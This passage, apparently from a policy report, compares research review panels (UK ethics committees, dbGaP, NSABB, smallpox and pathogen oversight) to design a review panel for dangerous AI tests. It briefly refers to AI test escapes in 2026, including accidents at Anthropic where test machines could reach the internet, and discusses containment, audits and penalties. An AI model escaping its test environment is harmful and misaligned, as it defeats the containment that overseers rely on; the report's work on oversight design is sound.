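UK research ethics committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025, about 30 times the Confidentiality Advisory Group's total, yet the two bodies' median times were similar, at 28 and 29 days. The ethics system relies on many committees and on unpaid members, who gave more than 75,000 hours in England in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*. The authority's *What we did infographic* (2025) counts 3,528 applications for ethics and related approval in the year to March 2025. That is roughly 21 hours per application, but the periods don't quite match and members also spent some of those hours on changes to existing studies.

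These committees also have a fast route, proportionate review, in which a few members consider studies with no material ethical issues by email or online. It handled 1,191 studies in 2025, or 30% of the total, with a median of 20 days. The share had fallen from 33% in 2018 to 21% in 2022, which the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* (2026) attributes partly to better sorting and partly to fewer student projects. A high share on the fast route therefore isn't always a sign of efficiency, since some of those studies may belong elsewhere.

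The American dbGaP committees for genetic data receive about 4,430 access requests a year from 1,123 lead researchers, according to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing to the White House budget office. The filing puts the system's federal cost at $7.5 million a year. Because each approval lasts one year, NIH also expects a similar number of renewals and closing reports. Exemptions that expire quickly are safer, but each expiry creates another case to handle.

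Evidence on how long dbGaP applicants wait is older and patchy. In a survey reported in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 of 80 users said applying and getting the data took less than three months, and another 30 said it took three to four. One commenter in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* wrote that several committees answered in one to three business days, while the cancer institute's committee took two months. That is one person's account, but it fits a system in which each committee has its own queue and can't pass applications to a less busy one.

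Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 members of data access committees around the world. About a third said their committee decided within a week, and 27% said it took a month or more. Six said their committee received more than 100 new requests a month, but only two said it reviewed that many, which suggests that some had growing backlogs. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete form, named by 71%, while 29% named disagreement among members about what the data's terms allowed. Having a clerk check forms on the day they arrive might therefore save more time than adding another expert.

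Software could do some of the sorting. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that compares coded limits on a dataset with the coded purpose of a request. In a trial, it agreed with a human committee on all 51 requests. A program that disagreed with the committee 5% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of doing this, so the trial doesn't show that errors are rare enough to drop human review. The program also checks only whether a purpose fits a category, so it can't judge whether a dangerous test is worth the risk.

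| Panel | Cases a year | Time limit or target | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality Advisory Group, full review | 74 (2025) | 60 days | Median 31 days for research, 25 for other purposes |
| Confidentiality Advisory Group, precedent | 56 (2025) | 30 days | Median 23 days for research, 15 for other purposes |
| UK ethics committees, all studies | 3,990 (2025) | 60 days | Median 28 to 29 days |
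| UK ethics committees, proportionate review | 1,191 (2025) | 21 days | Median 20 days |
| dbGaP committees | About 4,430 | Varies by committee | Days to months, in older accounts |
| US ethics boards | Many thousands | None in general | About 3 weeks at two independent boards, 18 at two in-house boards |
| European Health Data Space permits | Not yet running | 3 months, extendable by 3 | None yet |
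| US pathogen review body | New in 2026 | 90 days where practicable, 30 if expedited | None yet |

Under the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme, national bodies will issue permits to reuse health records, mostly from 2029. Its time limit for deciding applications and the American pathogen body's are several times longer than the English group usually takes. Lawmakers probably set these limits to allow for hard cases, but applicants will have to plan for the full limit until there is a record of actual decision times.

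### Why a busy panel slows down so suddenly

A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a small rise in demand can make a panel very slow if it is already working near capacity.

Suppose a panel can settle 5 cases a week on average and reviews them one at a time, in order of arrival. A new application waits for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review. If there are *L* cases in the system on average and each takes a fifth of a week, the average time from arrival to decision is *W* = (*L* + 1)/5 weeks. If 4 cases arrive each week and each stays for *W* weeks, then *L* = 4*W*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *W* = 1/(5 − 4) = 1 week.

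If arrivals rise by 19%, from 4 to 4.75 a week, the average wait quadruples from 1 week to 1/(5 − 4.75) = 4 weeks, and the average number of pending cases rises from 4 to 19. Once arrivals reach the capacity of 5 a week, the backlog grows without limit.

The model assumes that applications arrive independently at random, so they sometimes bunch together, and that most cases are short while a few are very long. It also assumes one queue, steady demand and no withdrawals. If every case took the same time, the wait at 4.75 arrivals a week would be 2.1 weeks instead of 4. But AI companies often release competing models within weeks of each other, so their applications would bunch more than the model assumes. A panel that meets only every few weeks would also add its own delay.

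A fast route helps a busy panel a lot even if it takes only a few cases. If staff take one of the 4.75 cases a week, and it would have taken the panel as long as the others, the wait falls from 4 weeks to 0.8. The improvement is smaller in practice because staff take the easy cases and leave the panel the hard ones. If the case would have taken half as long as the others, the wait falls to about 1.4 weeks, about a third of what it was.

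Spare capacity also determines how well a panel copes with a surge. UK proportionate reviews rose about 30% above normal levels between August and November 2023. The median review time rose to 26 days in the last quarter of the year, five over the target, but returned to normal in the next quarter, so the committees evidently had some spare capacity. In the model, a panel that usually gets 4 cases a week would build up about 3 extra cases during a three-month surge of that size and clear them in under three weeks. A panel that usually gets 4.75 would build up about 15 and need more than a year to clear them.

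### How many AI tests would there be?

Nobody publishes a count of high-risk AI tests, so any figure is a guess. The panel would first have to decide what counts as one case. A workable case would be a campaign, meaning all the runs of one model in one field, such as hacking or biology, in one test environment. Counting each run as a case wouldn't work, since a large developer carries out many thousands of them.

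A low guess is 100 testing campaigns a year, or two a week, somewhat more than the 74 full reviews the Confidentiality Advisory Group completed in 2025. This assumes that six developers each test five model versions a year in two fields, which makes 60 campaigns, and that outside evaluators add 40. A high guess is 1,200 a year, or 23 a week. Here ten developers each test 15 versions, counting internal ones, in two fields with three rounds of testing each, which makes 900 campaigns, and evaluators might add 300. At the English ethics committees' rate of 21 hours per application, 1,200 cases would take about 15 full-time people, and AI tests may well need more time per case.

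A panel that can do 5 full reviews a week could easily handle the low guess. At the high guess, its performance would depend almost entirely on how many campaigns were sorted into a fast route. If 80% were, 4.6 a week would remain for full review and the average wait would be 2.6 weeks. If only 75% were, 5.8 would remain and the backlog would keep growing. A designer who doesn't know the demand within a factor of ten should start with a narrow trigger and plenty of staff, then widen the trigger once there are real figures.

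Applications for access to models would be far more numerous, which makes them a job for fixed standards and class exemptions.

The most natural precedent for AI is probably an approved test environment, like the standard reporting system for rare diseases. Once the panel had approved the environment, a new model version could go through quickly unless it was much more capable than the last. But a precedent could also pass a fault from one test to the next, as it might have in Anthropic's four accidents, where the same outside partner built all the exercises. Staff would therefore have to check that the test machines can't reach the internet for every application, even when everything else is routine.

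### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

When a panel has reviewed enough similar cases, it can replace its precedents with a general rule and stop reviewing such cases. The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee did this with two kinds of work.

NIH set up the committee in 1974, when scientists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and some were worried enough to call for a pause in certain experiments. NIH's 1976 guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, including some with genes for powerful toxins, and set containment levels for the rest. The committee became an exemption panel in the strict sense in 1978, when NIH's director gained the power to make exceptions to the prohibitions after hearing its advice and public comments.

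One of the prohibitions covered cultures of more than 10 litres, and companies needed larger ones to make products such as insulin. The committee considered their requests one at a time. NIH then wrote standard containment rules for large vessels and left approvals to each institution's biosafety committee. By the early 1980s scientists could do most recombinant DNA experiments with local approval or none, because years of work had produced little evidence of the feared dangers.

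Gene therapy followed a similar course. The committee reviewed each proposed trial in public and approved the first treatment trial in 1990. As proposals multiplied, many resembled earlier ones, and the FDA was also reviewing them. NIH gave up its power of approval in 1997 and kept the committee to discuss novel trials in public. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine recommended reserving these discussions for exceptional cases. In 2019 NIH ended the reviews, renamed the committee and gave it a general role advising on new biotechnology.

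Jesse Gelsinger died two years after NIH gave up its approval role in 1997. His death is weak evidence that NIH did so too early, because the committee had approved his trial in 1995.

NIH could hand over the work because the risks had become familiar and someone else was competent to do it. Neither condition currently holds for AI testing, since a rule based on this year's models could be unsafe for next year's, and no regulator reviews AI tests the way the FDA reviews trials. An AI panel could still hand over routine work, but each general rule should lapse when a much more capable model arrives.

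General rules also need updating long after the panel stops reviewing cases. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years. The draft would extend them to all biohazards, cut paperwork for low-risk research and divide oversight among the federal government, institutions and individual researchers.

### When the panel doesn't answer

Even a panel that sorts its applications well will miss some deadlines, so its rules should cover what happens when it does. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act generally treats a regulator's silence as approval. By contrast, Dementias Platform UK, which lets researchers request data from about 40 long-running health studies in one place, treats a request as closed if the study's committee hasn't responded within 200 days, according to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*. The median response time is 28 days and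 the mean is 40, so a minority of requests must take far longer than the rest.

Approval by silence and refusal by silence differ most when a panel is overloaded. If 6 cases arrive each week and the panel can read 5, the queue grows until cases start to reach the deadline, and from then on about one in six expires unread. Approval by silence would let those unread tests go ahead, so refusal by silence is the safer default for dangerous tests.

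Refusal by silence causes problems, though. The applicant gets no reasons and may apply again, which makes the queue longer. The panel loses its main incentive to hire more staff, and members can avoid an awkward refusal by never deciding the case. The tuberculosis researchers whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 were in much the same position as these applicants. A panel's figures can also look better than they should if its median leaves out expired cases.

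Passing overdue applications for AI tests to a more senior official avoids most of these problems, provided that the prohibition stays in place, the case stays open and the official has a second deadline. The panel should also count the case as late in its published figures.

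## Judging a case and treating like cases alike

Panel members have to decide whether the activity in an application is worth its risks and whether the applicant could get the same benefit more safely. The second question is usually much easier to answer.

### What panels ask

An applicant for English or Welsh patient records must have a medical purpose and no reasonably practicable way to achieve it without breaching confidentiality, given the cost and available technology. The Confidentiality Advisory Group also considers the public interest, following the Health Research Authority's procedure in *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*.

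A specialist can check for alternatives, for example by asking whether hospital staff could remove the names before the researcher sees the records. The public interest is harder to judge. In advice on disclosing patients' personal details, the UK's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges found "little to no guidance" on how much weight to give each consideration.

The group (CAG) can support an application, support it provisionally, defer it or reject it. According to the Health Research Authority's *Guidance for CAG applicants*, a deferral means the application lacks the information members need, while a rejection means they had enough and advised against it. A panel for AI tests could use the same distinction, because a developer with a vague plan needs a different answer from one with a clear and dangerous plan.

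The Confidentiality Advisory Group considered an AI tool in March 2025. Researchers at the University of Manchester wanted to develop a program that would read clinic records and predict which cancer patients would suit early drug trials. They planned to first use other software to remove identifying words from doctors' notes, and the group asked how well that software worked. In a test on 220 files, it caught 89.5% of the words it should have removed.

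The group supported the project but treated the missed words as a breach of confidentiality. It extended the exemption to cover researchers who might see them, and gave the university three months to explain how it would stop the program from revealing patients' identities. It also told the researchers to delete a line on their patient poster that said the AI did not keep or copy the data. The members had a measured failure rate and set conditions as if the failures would happen. The minutes contain no estimate of how likely a patient was to be harmed.

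Committees that control genetic data mostly avoid weighing harms against benefits, since their main job is to check a project against the participants' consent.

Under the Common Rule, an American ethics board must check that researchers minimise the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The board is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, so it could approve a study that is safe for its volunteers without asking whether somebody might use the results to make a weapon. A panel for dangerous AI tests would spend most of its time on the harms to outsiders that ethics boards leave out, which pathogen reviewers also assess.

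### The break-even accident

Suppose an AI test is worth $10 million and an accident would cost $10 billion. The expected cost is the probability of an accident times $10 billion, so the test is worth doing only if that probability is below $10 million / $10 billion = 0.1%.

An expert who thinks the probability is 0.05% expects a net gain of $5 million and would approve the test. An expert who thinks it is 0.2% expects a net loss of $10 million and would refuse. Their estimates differ by 1.5 accidents per thousand tests, and experts rarely have the evidence to tell two such small probabilities apart.

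It takes a long safety record to show that the probability of an accident is low. Even if the true probability were 0.2% per test, there would be a 13.5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an accident. It takes about 3,000 tests without an accident to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.1%. At 100 tests a year, that would take 30 years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

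The value of the test is uncertain too. If it is worth only $5 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.05%. The applicant usually estimates the benefit, while most of the cost of an accident falls on other people.

A panel can make the problem easier by separately estimating how often tests escape their environment and how often an escape does enormous damage. Given the earlier rough guess of 100 to 1,200 campaigns a year, the six known escapes in 2026 would mean that between 0.5% and 6% of campaigns had one. None of the six came close to costing $10 billion, but so few cases are statistically compatible with up to about 40% of escapes ending in disaster. The panel still can't reliably calculate the overall probability of a disaster, but it can see that reducing escapes is worth a lot.

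Experts can also agree more easily on precautions than on approval. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves the probability of an accident pays for itself whenever the original probability is above 0.002%, so both experts would want it. If several precautions together cut the risk to a quarter, the pessimist's estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.05%, and both experts would approve the test even though their estimates still differ.

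This doesn't work when no precaution is available, for example when the dangerous thing is a piece of information that somebody wants to publish.

### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the US biosecurity board, the NSABB, reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is very dangerous to people who catch it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people.

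The board thought the main finding was important, because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. But the details would help others build such a virus. The board advised leaving out some of the methods to keep most of the benefit while reducing the danger.

In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised both papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, when it questioned the authors and had access to new data on the virus's spread and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes was 12 to 6. In a statement quoted by the medical news site MDedge, the board said that the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit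 calculation".

The majority thought the mutations in the papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority read the same Fouchier paper and concluded that the mutations did, because it thought the altered virus appeared to spread between ferrets and to be as harmful as the original strain.

Members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread, and that looking for the laboratory mutations could distract scientists from the ones that mattered in nature.

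Eighteen well-informed people spent two days with the authors and still disagreed about a basic fact, whether the paper described a dangerous virus. None of their published reasons includes a probability. If they had estimated one, it would probably have hidden this disagreement.

Both the papers and the evidence had changed before the board reversed its decision, so the reversal doesn't prove that it was inconsistent. Testing its consistency would have required a second board to review the original papers. The board itself made a more useful criticism, that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research, before a paper is ready to publish. By 2011 the viruses already existed. The board also wanted a way to share sensitive details only with people who needed them for public health, but nobody had set one up, so members had to choose between sharing the details with everyone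 and sharing them with almost no one.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two panels approve nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the applications carefully. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two panels achieved with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

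A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the panels agree no more than chance would predict.

Suppose two boards each approve 80 of the same 100 applications. Both approve 67 and both refuse 7, so they agree on 74%. If each board had picked its 80 at random, we would expect both to approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both to refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which means the boards' 74% agreement is less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

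The difference between percentage agreement and kappa is even larger when refusals are rare. If two boards each refuse 4 applications in 100 but never the same ones, they agree on 92% of cases and their kappa is slightly below zero. An exemption panel could realistically face this problem, and its few refusals matter far more than its many approvals. Kappa also depends on how often boards approve applications, so comparing a strict panel's kappa with a lenient panel's is risky.

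### The same application, several boards

In the classic American experiment, published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three seriously flawed medical research proposals to university ethics boards, and 22 boards reviewed them. The boards differed widely in how they applied ethical, scientific and consent standards. Because every proposal was flawed, the experiment couldn't show whether boards also disagree about good ones.

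Angell and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (2006), using 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three committees in one English health region. All three committees reached the same decision on 11 of them. Kappa was 0.29, but with so few applications the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.73, or from no real agreement to quite good agreement.

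*The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* describes a 2001 study by Plous and Herzog in which committees that review animal experiments judged studies from other institutions. Their agreement with the original committees was no better than chance. The home committees had approved almost all the studies, while the outside committees approved only a small percentage. The article attributes this to favouritism towards colleagues, a form of capture. That may be part of it, but the reviewers also reported that they had mostly or entirely failed to understand about 35% of the submissions, whereas a home committee can ask the scientist to explain.

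The UK has the best recent evidence because the Health Research Authority regularly sends one real application to many of its ethics committees and compares the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. The applications were for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections and a trial of boxes meant to make it safer for newborns to sleep beside their parents.

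These committees knew that they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers. Gale, Hyde and colleagues (2016) avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. With the Authority's help, they submitted a trial on feeding premature babies around blood transfusions to 12 committees whose members didn't know that others were reviewing it. When an administrator recognised the duplicate, the Authority asked the administrator to keep it secret. The researchers answered questions and gave standard written replies.

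The table also includes a later, less controlled case from *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, in which 60 boards decided whether researchers in one international study could skip asking for consent. The last column gives the probability that two randomly chosen boards from the group reached the same decision.

| Application | Boards | Decisions | Two random boards agree |
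|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine trial | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 refused | 49% |
| Sleep box trial | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 refused | 61% |
| Premature baby trial | 12 | 9 approved in the end, 3 refused | 59% |
| Waiver of consent, several countries | 60 | 44 agreed, 16 did not | 60% |

The 49% agreement on the herbal medicine trial is close to the minimum, since the most even split possible among 15 boards would give 47%. But that trial is an extreme case, because many members doubted that a placebo trial made sense for alternative medicine at all. The committees might also have agreed more on both exercise studies if they had been able to talk to the researchers.

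The committees agreed even less about what was wrong. They raised 130 different concerns about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its concerns that more than half of the committees had raised. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the premature babies.

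This score falls when a committee notices a real danger that all the others miss. A safety panel should want members who notice such dangers, so it shouldn't use the score to rate them. The score is a better guide to how many trivial points committees raise, and many of the unshared concerns were small corrections to forms and information sheets.

### How machine-learning experts compare

An AI testing panel would probably recruit many machine-learning researchers, and their largest conferences have tested how consistently they judge each other's papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, in which two committees separately reviewed the same 170 or so of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*,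 report a larger version from 2021 that analyzed 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reviewing the same paper.

In 2021 the two committees split on 203 papers, or 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have split on about 35%, so kappa was about 0.34. The 2014 figures give 0.31. Both values are close to the 0.29 for English ethics committees, although the tasks are quite different.

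The organisers later showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers they got, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7%, the reviewer said the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

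The most worrying result for a panel designer is how rarely the two sets of committees flagged the same papers for a separate ethics review. One set flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The two sets agreed on 96% of papers because both left nearly all of them unflagged, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.11.

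Conference reviewers mainly judge scientific merit, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the reviewers were unsure what to flag. Panel members with a specific list of dangers to look for should do better. A conference also has limited space, so it has to rank papers, while a panel can approve every safe test. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI panel shouldn't rely on experts to notice a danger that nobody has asked them about.

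### When disagreement is reasonable

Committees might disagree for good reasons, since two committees can consider the same facts carefully and still weigh them differently. Trace and Kolstoe think that some inconsistency is probably inevitable when people discuss ethics. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* argues that anyone who calls committees idiosyncratic should look at what happens in their meetings, not just at their decisions.

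The trial on premature babies partly supports this reply. Its researchers wanted to enrol every eligible baby unless the parents objected. All three committees that refused the trial thought this form of consent was invalid, and two of them considered it wrong for any randomised trial. That is a coherent moral position, and a committee that holds it should refuse the trial.

But the parents and the researchers did not choose their committee. If a national authority knows that a quarter of its committees reject a form of consent on principle, it can settle the question once for everybody. Leaving it to chance puts the committees' judgement ahead of the interests of everyone affected by it.

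The reply also applies only to disagreements about values. Reasonable people can differ on whether a test result justifies a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm to strangers. But whether a test machine can reach the internet is a question of fact, and a wrong answer is an error, like missing a mistake in a proof.

A single national panel makes disagreement less visible without removing it. No second panel can contradict its decisions, but they can still depend on which members came to the meeting. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* summarises interviews with members of Swedish animal ethics committees, which found that members' own ideas of ethics, the committee's traditions and its internal hierarchy all influenced decisions.

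### What makes panels more consistent

Many ethics boards have no record of earlier rulings to work from. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports researchers' complaints that each new board invents many of its own rules. The English patient-records system avoids this by writing down its precedents in categories. For most categories, the Health Research Authority describes how an applicant should stop using identifiable records when the work is done. It has discontinued two of the original categories. One category helps researchers whose old consent forms were too unclear for the organisation holding the records, but they can't use it to significantly widen what patients agreed to.

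Written precedents presumably leave panel members less room to disagree, because they all start from the same conditions, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Precedents can also make a panel consistently wrong, so a panel should be able to withdraw one as soon as a test that relied on it goes badly.

Structured forms have had a disappointing record. The Health Research Authority gives its ethics committees ten headings, such as the balance of risks and benefits, and its *Ethics review form* adds prompts under them, for example on where researchers will store data and for how long. All 20 committees in the sleep box exercise wrote their minutes on the standard template. Yet most of the 87 concerns came from fewer than half of the committees. Some committees recorded no issues under a heading, then listed such issues in the reasons for their decision. Judgements varied despite the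 forms, though there was no comparison group to show whether they would have varied more without them.

Evidence on calibration, in which reviewers practise on the same cases and compare their answers, is no more encouraging. By 2016 the Authority had numbered its shared exercises up to 20. It sends the results to the committees and uses them to plan training. The committees still disagreed a good deal, though nobody has shown whether they disagreed more before. In a study of grant reviews by Pier and colleagues (2017), four panels scored the same applications to NIH. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other. A panel that practises only on its own past cases could also drift away from other panels, so some of the practice cases should have answers from outsiders.

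Letting applicants answer questions seems to help more. In the trial on premature babies, 10 of the 12 committees initially asked for a written response, and 8 of those then approved the study. An earlier study that Trace and Kolstoe cite found that when researchers attended the meeting, committees were more likely to ask for changes than to refuse. Letting applicants respond removes disagreements caused by missing information. Answering in person might also give confident speakers an advantage, so a panel should ask for important answers in writing.

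Software can make simple decisions uniform. In its trial, the program DUOS matched a human committee's decision on every request for genetic data. It works only if people can write the limits on data use and the research proposals in standard terms. According to *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021), DUOS's developers could do this for 118 of 123 sets of limits and all 52 proposals. The agreement is impressive if the committee refused a good share of the requests, but a program that approved every request would also have matched a committee that did so.

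In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 71% of data access committee members named consistency as a benefit of such software, but this was their expectation rather than a measured result. Rahimzadeh and colleagues would use the software for yes-or-no questions and leave unusual cases, such as possible harm to a community, to people. For AI tests, a program could check that an application includes a record of a failed attempt to reach the internet.

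For dangerous tests, a panel could make use of disagreement by having two groups of members review each case separately. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. A safety panel would instead hold up a test if either group found a serious fault. If each group independently misses 30% of faults, both will miss only 9%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Requiring both groups to agree would also reduce approvals, from 80 to 67 in the kappa example, and some of the 13 applications no longer approved would be safe.

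The panel would also learn, slowly, how consistent it is. If it handled 100 cases a year and had two groups review 10% of them, it would get 10 comparisons a year, fewer than the 18 that gave Angell and colleagues such an uncertain answer. To get more comparisons, it could give old cases, with names removed, to members who had not seen them. It could also plant applications with a known fault, as GAO did with its fake medical device. If the panel caught all 20 faults planted in a year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so it would need to repeat the exercise for several years to narrow the estimate.

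## Setting conditions and checking that they are kept

After a panel approves a plan, the tester may add a task, bring in a contractor or move the model to another machine. Any of these changes can invalidate the panel's reasons for approving the plan, so the approval has to bind the tester to the details the panel relied on, and somebody has to check that the tester keeps to them.

Besides the purpose, the people and the end date, most approvals specify the place, the security measures, the events the applicant must report and the grounds for withdrawal. For an AI test, the purpose could be a list of permitted tasks, and the place could be one test network running one approved copy of the model. Any change would need an amendment. A condition such as "take appropriate precautions" is nearly useless because nobody can show that the tester broke it.

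### Yearly reviews of patient-record exemptions

Anyone who holds an exemption to use English or Welsh patient records without consent must report to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) every year. In the review form, CAG's *‘Section 251’ Support*, the holder explains how it has met each specific condition in its approval letter. A review that omits one of these conditions is invalid. The holder also reports patients' complaints, the public benefit so far, and any progress towards using anonymous data or getting consent, either of which would end the need for an exemption.

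Every organisation that handles the records must also have its security approved. In England each one assesses itself against a national standard for security, and the review isn't valid until NHS England has confirmed that all of them meet it. An AI panel should copy this rule, because an outside partner may build the test environment, as happened in Anthropic's accidents.

NHS England and other holders of records can also ask whether an applicant's review is valid before they release any data, so a missing form can stop a project without anyone imposing a penalty. Similarly, a company that hosts a model could check that a tester's permission is current before each session.

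The weakness is that the group learns most of this from the exemption holder. Audits of data users have found problems that such reports can miss. In a 2022 investigation, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that NHS Digital, which then ran the national data collections, had found serious breaches of its data agreements at companies and universities but had let them keep their access. Letting a user keep access can be reasonable if the user fixes the fault, since cutting off the data may also end useful research. But a user who expects to keep access whatever the auditors find has little reason to prepare for an audit.

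NHS England has since moved towards secure data environments, in which researchers analyse records on a controlled system instead of receiving a copy that they must promise to delete. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on family doctors' records, goes further. Researchers write their programs on dummy data, and the platform runs them on the real records and publishes a log of what it ran.

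### Live smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the strictest conditions on where research can be done. After smallpox was eradicated, countries destroyed or handed over their stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, until only two laboratories officially held any: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in Russia. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, planned to have these stocks destroyed in 1999 but decided that year to keep them temporarily for research. WHO then set up the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research.

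The two laboratories need approval for each project that uses live virus. They submit proposals to WHO, scientific advisers review them, and the committee considers whether the work is still essential for public health. The committee normally meets once a year, reviews the results of approved projects and reports to the Assembly through WHO. Separate WHO teams inspect both laboratories for safety and security roughly every two years. Scientists elsewhere may not hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome.

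Research with live smallpox virus helped support American approval of two antiviral drugs, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. But the "temporary" retention of the virus has lasted more than 25 years. Each new drug or vaccine leaves another question that the live virus could help to answer, and the people who know most about those questions tend to be those doing the research. An AI panel that renews a permission each year could likewise keep extending it unless the original approval states what result would end the work.

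WHO can't punish either laboratory, so the system depends on the American and Russian governments allowing inspectors in. Inspectors also see only the places they know about. In 2014, US government scientists found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, two of which held live virus.

Limiting the smallpox virus to two buildings works less well now that scientists can build viruses from ordered DNA. A Canadian team did this with horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in work published in 2018. Limiting where an AI model is kept would work even less well, since anyone with the model's files can copy them in hours. Inspectors could confirm that a test machine is secure and never learn that a second copy exists elsewhere.

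### Audits and penalties for pathogen research

Under the July 2026 American policy, the institution's own review entity checks each approved project every year, so the reviewers are the researchers' colleagues. The entity compares the work with the risk mitigation plan and may update the plan if the funding agency approves the change.

The duty to halt at once and report within 24 hours applies to work that may have become prohibited. If an approved project merely becomes riskier, the researcher should still halt it and notify the institution and the agency, which decide whether the plan needs changing. Halting first makes sense because a researcher who had to wait for a ruling would have reason to continue the work until then.

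For proposals that researchers declare harmless, the main check is a random audit of up to 25% of the declarations each year. If the review body audits the full 25%, it has a 25% chance of drawing any one false declaration. If researchers file ten false declarations, the probability of drawing none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the body has about a 94% chance of drawing at least one.

Selecting a false declaration for audit is easier than recognising it, because the auditor sees a plan written to look harmless. If auditors recognise half of the false declarations they select, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or 74%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 22%. The 25% audit rate is also a maximum. At a rate of 5%, the body would have only a 40% chance of selecting at least one of the ten, and auditors would still have to recognise it.

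If agencies considered 10,000 life sciences proposals a year, a body auditing 25% of them would have to check 2,500 files, or about ten every working day, while also reviewing the dangerous proposals. It would probably catch more by auditing a small random sample and spending the rest of its time on proposals with warning signs, such as an unusual pathogen or a laboratory that has made mistakes before.

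The U.S. government can revoke a violator's current funding and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years, and it may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. Suppose an honest declaration would cost a laboratory $100,000 in delay, and a ban would cost it $2 million. Lying then saves the laboratory money on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. If 25% of declarations are audited and auditors recognise half of the false ones, the chance is 12.5%, but if they recognise only one in ten, it falls to 2.5%, which is low enough for lying to save money.

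Colleagues may catch more violations than auditors do. Funding recipients must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses, and a private person who knows of the fraud can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. A technician who knows that a laboratory is breaking its conditions could therefore have a strong financial reason to report it.

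A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can also get the five-year ban. This encourages researchers to look carefully, but it also gives someone who notices the problem three months late a good reason to keep quiet. An AI panel should promise much lighter treatment to testers who report their own mistakes, since in 2026 the public learned about most of the testing accidents from the testers.

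Nobody knows yet how well the policy works. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities, and CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy gives two different descriptions of which institutions need one.

A ban on funding would have little effect on an AI company that gets its money from investors and customers. Fining the company, or making it pay an outside team to run its dangerous tests, would be better than refusing its applications for a few years, because it might then release models that nobody had tested properly.

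### Conditions for an AI test

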